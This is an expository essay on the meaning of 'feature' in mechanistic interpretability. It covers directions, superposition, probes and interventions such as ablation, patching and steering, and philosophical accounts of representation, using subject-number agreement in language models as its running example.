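# What counts as a "feature" in mechanistic interpretability

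## What the word "feature" can refer to inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure but not what it learns, and nobody can read what it has learned directly from the millions or billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers therefore look for parts of the computation that they can understand one at a time, and they usually call such a part a "feature".

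The word "feature" has no settled meaning. It sometimes refers to a property of the input, such as a sentence having a plural subject, and sometimes to something in the network that responds to that property, such as a neuron. Some papers switch between the two meanings, which makes it hard to tell what a disagreement about features is about.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", English requires a singular verb because the subject is "key", even though the nearest noun is plural. A model that gives "is" a higher probability than "are" cannot be using only the last word. The number of the subject, singular or plural, is an input property, meaning something true or false of an input,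 or a quantity that the input has.

The model processes the prompt in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers, the list has 512 entries. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it received, so information from early layers can remain available to later ones. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activation at each position separately. The MLP contains neurons in the usual sense: units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

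An activation with 512 entries is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and how far an activation lies along it is a single number. Multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products gives that number. Each neuron has its own direction, the axis along which only that neuron's value changes, but there are infinitely many other directions.

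Subject number (whether the subject is singular or plural) lies along one of these other directions. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searched six language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and found a single axis for subject number in the late layers of each. An activation's position along this axis predicts, almost linearly, how strongly the model prefers "are" and "were" to "is" and "was".

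### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. To build one for subject number, they run labelled sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit the classifier to the labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) does this for Pythia models, starting from a corpus of about 1.58 million sentences. For each real probe, it also trains a second one on control labels. The gap between the two scores helps separate what the activations contain from what a classifier can learn to fit on its own.

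A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses that information. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that altering some of Pythia-70M's internal markers on plural nouns had no effect on the verb. The model therefore seems to carry some information about grammatical number that it doesn't use for the verb.

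To find out what the network uses, researchers change an activation while the model is running and see how the output changes. The common methods are ablation, patching and steering.

Ablating a direction deletes an activation's component along it. If *h* is an activation, measured from the average activation, and *q* is a direction of length one, the ablated activation is *h* − (*q*·*h*)*q*. Schiffman scored each model by the probability that it favors plural verbs more strongly on a plural prompt than on a singular one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Deleting the number axis lowered the score to 0.25 or less in every model, while deleting everything else left it at 0.91 or more. (A score well below chance is odd if the ablation only erased information. Perhaps other nouns in the prompt then push the model toward the wrong verb form.) Subtracting the component twice, *h* − 2(*q*·*h*)*q*,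 mirrors the activation, so that singular becomes plural. On "The key next to the cabinets", this lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Patching copies a value from one run of a model into another. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses pairs such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns it on the first with part of the activation replaced by its value from the second. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "are", the replaced part carried at least some of the difference in grammatical number. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, and measures how much of the contrast between the two prompts each head restores.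 Some authors call the procedure an interchange intervention.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, often at every token, while the model generates text. Schiffman steered GPT-2 Medium along the number axis after the prompt "We hold these truths to be self-evident:", and the model continued "that all men is created equal". The errors also appeared in verbs not used to find the axis, such as "has" and "have", which suggests that the axis represents grammatical number in general rather than affecting only four particular words.

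### Vehicle and content

Suppose now that someone reports: "Pythia-70M has a plural feature." Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that such a sentence can mean two things, and they borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind to separate them. The vehicle of a representation is the internal state that does the representing. The content is the property, object or relation that it represents. (Williams had drawn the distinction earlier, in the post *What the hell is a representation anyway*.)

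If "feature" means the vehicle, a report of a plurality feature in Pythia-70M is about something inside the model, perhaps a neuron or a direction. Researchers can identify its layer, measure its angle to other directions, and delete it. If "feature" means the content, the report is that plurality is one of the properties the model represents. Plurality itself is not inside the model, so ablating part of the model doesn't make the word "keys" any less plural.

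The two readings give different counts of the plural features in Pythia-70M. Solinsky and Pakhomov decomposed the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. This report calls the units of that set latents, although many authors call them features. At the first MLP, three different latents made the model choose plural verbs when the experimenters activated them on singular nouns. Another latent, in the embedding layer where tokens first become vectors, seemed to respond only to plural nouns for human beings, such as "children". These results show at least four vehicles but only one content, or two if plural nouns for human beings are counted separately from plurals in general.

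The position where a network encodes a property can also change between layers. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) found that in BERT, an older language model, the encoding of the subject's number (singular or plural) starts at the subject's position and has moved to the verb's position by the final layer.

"These two networks share a feature" is ambiguous in the same way. Schiffman trained three small transformers, from different random starting points, to predict the same four-state random process. In each, a three-dimensional subspace of the activations was enough to do the task. The three subspaces were nearly at right angles to one another, with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a change of coordinates, however, what they encode agrees almost perfectly, with correlations near 0.99. The networks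 therefore share features if "feature" means what is encoded, but hardly at all if it means the part of the activation space that encodes it.

Researchers can find a vehicle without knowing its content. For one latent in Pythia-70M, the effects and the activations suggest different contents. Switching it on at the end of prompts like "The man that the dog bites" makes plural verbs more likely, which suggests the label "plural subject". But when the model runs without intervention, the latent's strength depends on whether "dog" is singular or plural, not on whether "man" is. Philosophers call an account of what determines a vehicle's content a theory of content.

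Recent papers differ on whether a feature is a vehicle or its content, and not all of them make the distinction explicit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) takes the simplest vehicle view, in which a feature is any subspace of a layer's representation, and whether it means anything is left to experiment. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, which is also a vehicle, but one picked out by a particular method. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) takes the content view and defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes. It calls the direction a "feature vector" and the strength of the pattern's presence a "feature activation". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, combines the two views.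 It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts some concept and has a causal bearing on it.

### Directions, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The most widely held view about vehicles is that they are directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. As *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) puts it, a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors:

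*h*(*x*) ≈ α₁(*x*)φ₁ + α₂(*x*)φ₂ + … + αₘ(*x*)φₘ

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation on input *x*, each φ is a fixed direction, and each α is the strength of the corresponding feature in that input. The features add linearly, but their strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways. This must be true for subject number, since finding the subject of an English sentence takes some parsing.

In an example from Solinsky and Pakhomov, a network with three-dimensional activations encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). The word "dog" has all three at strength one, so its activation is (1, 1, 1). If the three are re-encoded as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), the activation for "dog" becomes (8, 1.5, 7). The outputs stay exactly the same if the weights of the next layer change to match and no nonlinear function comes in between. Each entry of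 the activation originally stood for one thing, but now the first entry goes up by 0.5 for a noun, 1.5 for a singular and 6 for an animal, so it means nothing in particular by itself.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues, cited by Solinsky and Pakhomov, found examples in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Neurons like these are the main reason the field moved from neurons to directions as its unit of analysis.

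Whether to expect neurons that each represent one feature depends on the part of the network. In the residual stream, nothing singles out the individual entries, so one could re-encode everything as in the example without changing the network's behavior. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the layer a privileged basis and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Many neurons in such layers are still polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

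In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that this can happen, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They invented a list of features *x*, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions, *h* = *Wx*, and then reconstructs it as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). Training penalises errors on more important features more heavily. Each column of *W* is the direction that the network assigns to one feature, so one can read the directions straight from *W*.

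When a network has two dimensions for five features, how it stores them depends on how rare they are. If the features are always present, the network stores only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. If each is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

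Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if they have length one and a single feature is present at full strength, its two neighbours each give a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the two far ones about −0.81, although all four are absent. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero, and a slightly negative *b* removes the 0.31 but also shrinks the true reading a little. If neighbouring features are present together, their false signals add up and the network makes mistakes. Rare features seldom coincide, so the arrangement is still worthwhile for them. Spaces with many dimensions also have far more room than the pentagon suggests, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

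Large language models probably use superposition too, but this is unproven, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they can occur without it. In the re-encoding example, every neuron is polysemantic even though there are only three features in three dimensions. Barez and colleagues also cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise in training even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable directions in activations without superposition, so their success does not settle the question either.

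The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which directions best describe everything a network represents, and a weak form, in which they describe some things well. The weak form has good support, and subject number is one of the best examples. Hao found that BERT's choice of verb form depends on a linear encoding of subject number, and that manipulating this encoding has predictable results. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form, including representations spread over multiple interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings.

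All these claims assume a list of features. The toy networks have one because the experimenters wrote it, and features built into synthetic data like this are called ground-truth features. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so the claim that it has "more features than dimensions" doesn't specify what is being counted. If every property that can be read off along some direction is a feature, the claim is trivially true, since there are infinitely many directions. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

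### Three working definitions from 2022

Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find, and offer three candidates. All three concern content, in Williams and colleagues' sense, although the last identifies that content through a vehicle.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. This includes whether the subject of a sentence is plural, but also whether "the subject is plural or the sentence mentions a cat". The objection is that the properties that had caught researchers' attention look like basic abstractions for reasoning about the data and recur across different models, unlike arbitrary combinations such as the second example. Elhage and colleagues write that "cat" and "car" are two features, whereas "cat + car" seems to be a mixture of features, a distinction this definition can't make.

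One could instead require a feature to be a property that humans understand. This excludes most of the odd mixtures and fits the examples, which are all easy to understand. But it makes a network's features depend on what people know. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding network, relies on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, it would be strange to deny that the structure is a feature until someone describes it.

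Elhage and colleagues wrote "Toy Models of Superposition" with another definition in mind, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large neural network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves are a feature by this definition because curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges in images, appear in one capable vision model after another. A property that shares its neurons with others in today's networks still counts if a larger network would reliably give it its own neuron. The definition excludes "cat + car" without relying on whether humans can understand it.

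They call the definition "slightly circular" but do not explain why. Presumably this is because the definition is supposed to settle which properties count as single ones, but we must already know that to tell whether a neuron is dedicated to one property or to a mixture.

In a footnote, they add a more practical concern. The definition requires only that each feature get its own neuron at some network size, so a network of any size may still have many of its features in superposition. The definition therefore helps confirm features that already have neurons, but it is of little use in the much more common case of features that researchers only suspect or see only in superposition.

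The definition also leaves open which large network to imagine. Architecture matters because neurons in the relevant sense exist only where there is a privileged basis, so a property might get a neuron in one design and none in another. The training data matter at least as much. Mandarin verbs do not change with the number of the subject, so a network trained only on Mandarin might never dedicate a neuron to subject number, however large it was. On this definition, one could not say whether subject number is a feature without first specifying the language. Size matters too. A very large network might have one neuron for plural nouns that refer to people and another for plural nouns that refer to things, but none for plurals in general. It would be odd if that meant "plural" was not a feature of the much smaller Pythia-70M. Even when all of this is fixed, the definition describes a hypothetical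 network, so it does not establish whether the network being studied represents the property, let alone uses it.

Three months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-authored, Olah covered much of the same ground in a note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. There he preferred a slightly different definition, that features are whatever "independent units" a representation can be decomposed into, though he granted that it is fuzzier. The note compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. Activations correspond to the program's memory, and features to the variables that a reverse engineer must find in it before any instruction makes sense. Both texts warn against settling on a definition too early.

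Researchers now use the word "feature" in four ways. Some hold that a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses to produce its output. For others, a feature is a variable in the algorithm that the network runs. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* reports that people in the field, when asked for a definition, tend to answer "computational primitives of the algorithm". In much practical work, a feature is a direction in the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder or a similar method. Williams and colleagues recommend a pluralist view, in which a feature is a unit in a description that researchers choose for a purpose. The best description for controlling a model's outputs may therefore differ from the best one for detecting deception.

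## Features as input properties that the network represents and uses

In one sense, a feature is an input property that the network both represents and uses. In Williams and colleagues' first-pass account, something inside the model corresponds to an external condition, and the model uses that condition to carry out a task. The account includes use because features are usually meant to explain something. Someone who reports a plural feature in Pythia-70M may want to explain why the model puts "are" after "The keys", and that explanation works only if the model prefers "are" because one of its internal states encodes a plural subject.

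The definition is only as clear as the words "represents" and "uses". Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued about what both words mean, mostly for people and animals, and several have recently tried to specify when a neural network represents or uses a property.

### Why correlation is not enough

Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings about a tree's age, because each reliably varies with the thing it indicates. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, calls this natural information and follows the philosopher Fred Dretske in separating it from representation. Natural information exists whether or not any system uses it.

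If correlation were enough for representation, nearly everything would represent something. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a person's heart rate would represent their excitement, and that causes and effects would represent each other. It would also be unclear what a given state represents. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and certain textures, and the correlations alone don't determine which of these it represents.

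Correlation alone also can't explain how a representation could be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cutouts shaped and moving like worms in the same way they hunt real worms. The frog's internal signal correlates very well with the presence of "a worm or a worm-shaped piece of cardboard", and if the signal represents that, the frog has made no mistake. To say that the frog mistook cardboard for a worm, we need a reason to think that the signal represents only worms.

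Many philosophers find that reason in what the signal is for. Their theories, known as teleosemantics, explain a state's content by its function, and usually explain that function by a history of selection or learning. If frogs have the signal because it helped their ancestors catch food, a strike at cardboard is an error by that standard. Proponents disagree about whether the mechanism that produces the signal matters more than the one that responds to it, and researchers still dispute exactly what the frog's signal represents.

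Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, first posted in 2023, uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory as its main example. Shea's central notion is the task function, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. In this theory, a component represents a property if it carries correlational information about the property and that information helps to explain how the system performs its task function.

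This carries over to neural networks fairly easily, because training stabilises a network's behaviour and engineers write down the training objective. But a model such as BERT is pre-trained on one objective and fine-tuned on another, and language models perform tasks that nobody trained them for and that appear only in the prompt. Harding avoids the question of which task counts by letting the researcher name one, so her verdicts are relative to that task. A layer might represent subject number for the task of choosing verb forms but not for judging whether a film review is positive.

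### Harding's three criteria, and how to measure information

Harding divides the network at the activation under study. The layers below turn an input *s* into an activation *h*(*s*), and the layers above turn *h*(*s*) into an output, which the task scores as better or worse. The candidate vehicle is the whole pattern of activations over the task's inputs, which she writes *h*(*D*). This pattern represents a property *Z* if it meets three criteria:

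- **Information:** the pattern carries information about *Z*.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, since different philosophical accounts would specify them differently.

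Her measure of information is mutual information:

*I*(*Z*;*h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*)

*H*(*Z*) is the entropy of *Z*, the average uncertainty about the property before we look at the activation. If half the subjects in the task are plural, *H*(*Z*) is one bit. *H*(*Z*|*h*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. If the activation always determines whether the subject is plural, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If the activation is unrelated to whether the subject is plural, all the uncertainty remains and the mutual information is zero.

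Nobody can compute *H*(*Z*|*h*) directly for a large network, because that would require knowing how likely a plural subject is given every possible activation. A probe provides a bound instead. For each activation it outputs a probability for "singular" and one for "plural", and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct label. This loss equals *H*(*Z*|*h*) plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the best ones that the activation allows. The penalty is never negative, so the loss is at least *H*(*Z*|*h*), and therefore:

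*I*(*Z*;*h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss

Suppose a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every sentence. Its loss is about 0.15 bits, so if *H*(*Z*) is one bit, the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about subject number. (Strictly, the bound holds for the expected loss, which the loss on a test set only estimates.)

A high loss proves much less, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to extract it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. An adult can surely follow any clues the child can, but may also succeed where the child fails.

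The information criterion is very easy to meet. Each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, and this computation cannot add information about the input. The raw text therefore carries at least as much information about whether the subject is singular or plural as any later layer does, so if information were enough, the raw text would represent this property at least as well as any of those layers.

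### Testing for use

According to Harding, the network uses the information that *h*(*s*) carries about *Z* if its output would be worse if the activation carried less of this information but were otherwise unchanged. Testing this counterfactual requires an intervention that meets two conditions, which Harding calls the ablate condition and the control condition.

The ablate condition specifies what it takes to remove information from a single activation. Mutual information can't serve here, because it is defined over a whole distribution of activations. Harding looks instead at how certain a probe is. A probe *g* that gives "singular" 0.99 and "plural" 0.01 is nearly certain, and the entropy of its prediction is about 0.08 bits. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is one bit, the maximum. An intervention *a*, which replaces *h*(*s*) with *a*(*h*(*s*)), satisfies the ablate condition if

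*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*)))

for every successful probe *g* that is a plausible stand-in for the way the later layers read the property.

The control condition is about everything else that the activation encodes. For every other property *Y*, successful and plausible probes for *Y* must give nearly the same predictions as before:

*D*_KL(*g*_Y(*h*(*s*)) ‖ *g*_Y(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) ≈ 0

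*D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

If the intervention meets both conditions, the researcher checks whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". In an example Harding takes from one of her referees, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent before the intervention. If it gives each 50 per cent afterwards, that is evidence that it was using the subject's grammatical number. If it instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its predictions may be worse, but it still favours the singular, so the intervention must have damaged something else.

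Schiffman's deletion of the number axis only partly passes this test. A model that has merely lost the subject's number should give the two verb forms about equal probability, but these models favoured the wrong one. The axis clearly affects the choice of verb, but deleting it did not merely remove the subject's number.

Harding shows why the control condition matters with the sentence "The man with the children … at us", which BERT has to complete. BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose we think it does so by representing the number of each noun and the sentence's dependency parse (which words depend on which), and probes find both in the activations. We then intervene to remove the information about number and predict that "waves" and "wave" will become about equally likely, and they do.

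But suppose the intervention has also damaged the parse without our noticing. Without a parse, BERT may fail to identify whether "man" or "children" is the subject. That alone could make it give the two verbs similar probabilities, even if it still represented the number of both nouns. Requiring the output to get worse in an expected way doesn't rule this out, since the output changed exactly as predicted. Only a probe for the parse would reveal the damage, and the researcher has to think of training one.

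### The possibility of error

Harding includes the third criterion because researchers often want to explain a network's failures. In a hypothetical example, BERT has been fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation would make no sense if BERT had no information about parts of speech, because it then couldn't represent them, even wrongly. Misrepresentation requires that the activations carry this information in general, and that on this sentence the later layers treat the activation as they would a verb's.

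To test the explanation, a researcher would apply what Harding calls a correct intervention, which changes the activation so that the output of every plausible probe moves closer to the true label, here "noun", while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. This test is most informative on inputs that the network gets wrong, whereas the test for use is most informative on inputs it handles well.

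A related intervention, modify, changes the activation to push the probes' output towards any label distribution the researcher chooses. Harding's other example suggests why labels are sometimes distributions. When GPT-3 is told that "the doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asked who was unwell, it answers "the patient", but if "he" replaces "she", it answers "the doctor". This may be because it represents the doctor as male. The sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so the correct label would presumably be an even split. If this explanation is right, pushing the probes' output towards an even split should make the two answers more alike.

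Wu also treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a mark of representation, but requires the error to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just as a mismatch in an outside observer's judgement. Harding's standard comes from a task that the researcher specifies, so a network could pass her test and fail Wu's. Harding's standard seems sufficient for explaining why a model failed at a task people gave it, but whether the model has a standard of its own is a further question about the nature of minds.

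### Why the tests are hard to carry out

We can inspect every weight in the later layers, so we know exactly what arithmetic they perform on an activation, but that arithmetic isn't labelled with the properties it uses. The later layers also need not contain anything resembling a probe that outputs an explicit answer to "singular or plural?". Harding therefore uses probes as proxies for the ways the later layers might read a property. She suggests that a plausible probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same family should do as well. Both constraints allow exceptions, and she calls fully characterising plausible probes an open problem.

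Poorly chosen probes can cause errors in either direction. If the probes for number read it differently from the later layers, the intervention may leave intact the information that the network uses. The output then stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use number. If the probes for other properties are poorly chosen, the researcher may miss damage to those properties that changes the output, and wrongly conclude that the network uses number.

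Linear probes may not be enough. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss two features that share a single dimension, like the opposite pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each. Real networks contain nonlinear functions like the ReLU, so their later layers may read properties that a linear probe mostly misses.

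Iterative null space projection, a well-known method for removing information, shows how hard it is to satisfy the ablate and control conditions together. The researcher trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until linear probes fail. Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced the method, showed that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property afterwards. So if any nonlinear probe is plausible, the method may not even satisfy the ablate condition.

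The same method also removes too much. It makes linear probes as uncertain as possible, whereas the ablate condition requires only that the probes become less certain. Deleting a direction also weakens every property whose direction overlaps with it. Harding notes that some overlap is guaranteed when there are more properties than dimensions, as there are in superposition. In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, deleting one feature's direction leaves each neighbouring feature with about 90 per cent of its reading and each of the two far ones with about 35 per cent. Overlaps can be much smaller in a space with many dimensions. An overlap of 0.1 reduces a feature's reading by only 1 per cent, though such losses can add up if the method deletes many directions.

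Researchers cannot train a probe for every other property, but probes take little compute, so Harding advises controlling for many, starting with those that figure in plausible explanations of the model's behaviour. Keeping the overall change to the activation small also helps, as does comparing its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. Researchers can test the intervention on inputs for which the property is irrelevant. If the output gets worse there too, the intervention has probably disturbed something else. Harding also proposes adjusting the activation in small steps to change the output of the probe for *Z*, with a penalty for any change in the outputs of the probes for other properties.

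No intervention, however, could leave literally every other property intact. In a sentence that mentions a cat, removing the information about the subject's number affects both "the subject is plural" and the separate property "the subject is plural and the sentence mentions a cat". The researcher must therefore decide in advance which properties count as separate candidates, which comes close to deciding which properties could be features. Some properties also occur together so consistently in the training data that nobody can change one without the other. In such cases, Harding says, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the network represents.

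Patching needs no probes, but it can change more than the intended property. To change only the represented subject number, an activation copied from a sentence with a different subject number must represent that number correctly and everything else as the original activation does. Two sentences that differ in one respect to a human reader may differ in several for the network, since networks sometimes react differently to inputs that look the same to us. Interventions can also mislead by producing activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

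Harding presents her tests as an ideal that experiments can approximate, so evidence that a property is a feature is stronger when the intervention makes more probes give wrong answers, leaves more other properties unchanged, and worsens the output in a more specific way.

### Yetman's account without the error criterion

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a property, and leaves open whether they are all necessary. The state must carry information about the property, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the property, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in circumstances. Finally, the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

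Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto. A driver who uses the map to navigate exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. The map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the driver does is related to the ink.

Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't tie representation to a particular task. A map that explains how a driver got from Union Station to the Eaton Centre should also explain other journeys through the city. Similarly, if a layer represents subject number, that should help explain all of the model's behaviour that depends on subject number. This requirement makes claims of representation more informative but harder to test. Yetman concedes that there is no general threshold for robustness and that how much is enough still depends partly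 on the task and the environment.

Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether using it succeeds. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, and someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will still do well on the highways.

These cases show that a correct representation doesn't always lead to success, or an incorrect one to failure, but not that something can be a representation without being able to be wrong. The highway example even depends on the map being wrong about the other streets. Harding's criterion only requires that errors be possible, and she grants that they don't always make the output worse. Dropping the criterion can also leave it unclear what a representation represents, because Yetman's conditions seem to hold for the frog's signal whether we say it represents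 worms or "worms and worm-shaped cardboard". This is a gap in Yetman's account rather than a contradiction, since Yetman explicitly leaves open what determines content.

One of Yetman's examples is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained to continue transcripts of the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After they retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, so it can't simply have memorised the games. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to read from the activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty. When they altered the activations to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

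This is strong evidence of use. Harding's standard would also require that flipping one square leave the probe outputs for all the other squares unchanged. The choice of property also affects what probes find. Li and colleagues had labelled the squares "black", "white" or "empty", and with those labels only nonlinear probes succeeded. Anyone who looked for colours and accepted only linear probes would have concluded that the model did not represent the board in a usable form. Use can also vary within a game. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, the model often determined its move before it had computed the state of the board.

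### Usable information and used information

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, try to sort out what different fields mean by "representation". They distinguish four aspects: a state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. When a rat is looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to read from its neural activity but useless for finding the food. The identity of an object in view is often useful, but the retina's output doesn't yet carry it in a format that a simple decoder could read.

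Baker and colleagues then describe three conceptions of representation. The broadest counts any state that carries information as a representation, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* comes close to this when it defines a feature as an input pattern that a layer encodes. A narrower conception requires the information to be useful or in a usable format. The narrowest, like the definition in this section, requires that the network actually use the information. Baker and colleagues don't rank the three conceptions, because each suits different questions. Showing that a linear probe can read a property helps explain how a network could perform a task, but showing how the network does perform it requires evidence that it uses the property.

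Layers can't add information about the input, but they can put it in a more usable format by making it easier to extract. For example, the raw text already contains the subject's grammatical number, but the model has to identify which noun is the subject before it can use that information to choose the verb form.

Yetman requires that the system be able to exploit the information, which seems to involve more than a usable format. But in practice, Yetman infers that a network can exploit information if at least one carefully chosen probe can decode it. This inference is unjustified because the information may be in a convenient format but in the wrong place. In a language model that reads from left to right, for example, the final layer's activation at the subject's position affects only the prediction of the next word. A probe may decode the subject's number perfectly from that activation,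 but the activation can't influence a verb that comes five words later.

Whether a network counts as using a property also depends on where we look for the effects. Baker and colleagues note that working memory can hold information that never influences behaviour because no occasion to act on it arises. Harding's test measures effects on the output, so it would miss this kind of internal use. She suggests also measuring the effect on the next layers, by converting each layer's activation into word probabilities with the model's own output weights. If the network has a backup, removing a property it uses may have no effect. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, where preventing only one would not have saved it.

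*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical standard that neuroscientists often adopt. Under this standard, a pattern of activity is a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. This is close to Harding's criteria for information and use, but it has no explicit control condition and doesn't require that a representation can be wrong. It is easier to apply, but it would accept the misleading result in the example of the man with the children.

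Any standard that depends on probes may miss features that are hard to read. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Such a system could depend on a property at every step while its internal states looked like noise to anyone without the key.

They also report a milder case from an ordinary small network, which they trained to compute two properties of its input, one easy and one highly nonlinear. It computed both without error on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, where the network treats the two properties in the same way, the easy one accounted for more than half of the variance in the activations and the nonlinear one for only about 5 per cent. The share of variance a property accounts for is therefore a poor guide to how much the network uses it.

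### Intermediate steps and coming outputs

Some things researchers call features don't seem to be properties of the input. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* distinguishes three kinds. "Apple" describes the input, "food and hunger" belongs to an intermediate processing step, and "reach arm" and "open mouth" describe what the system is about to do. All three kinds may occur in the same layer, which could be one reason features are hard to interpret. People often try to describe a feature by the inputs that activate it when it concerns a later step or the output. The paper therefore prefers a broader definition, in which a feature represents "a unit of data that is useful for future computations".

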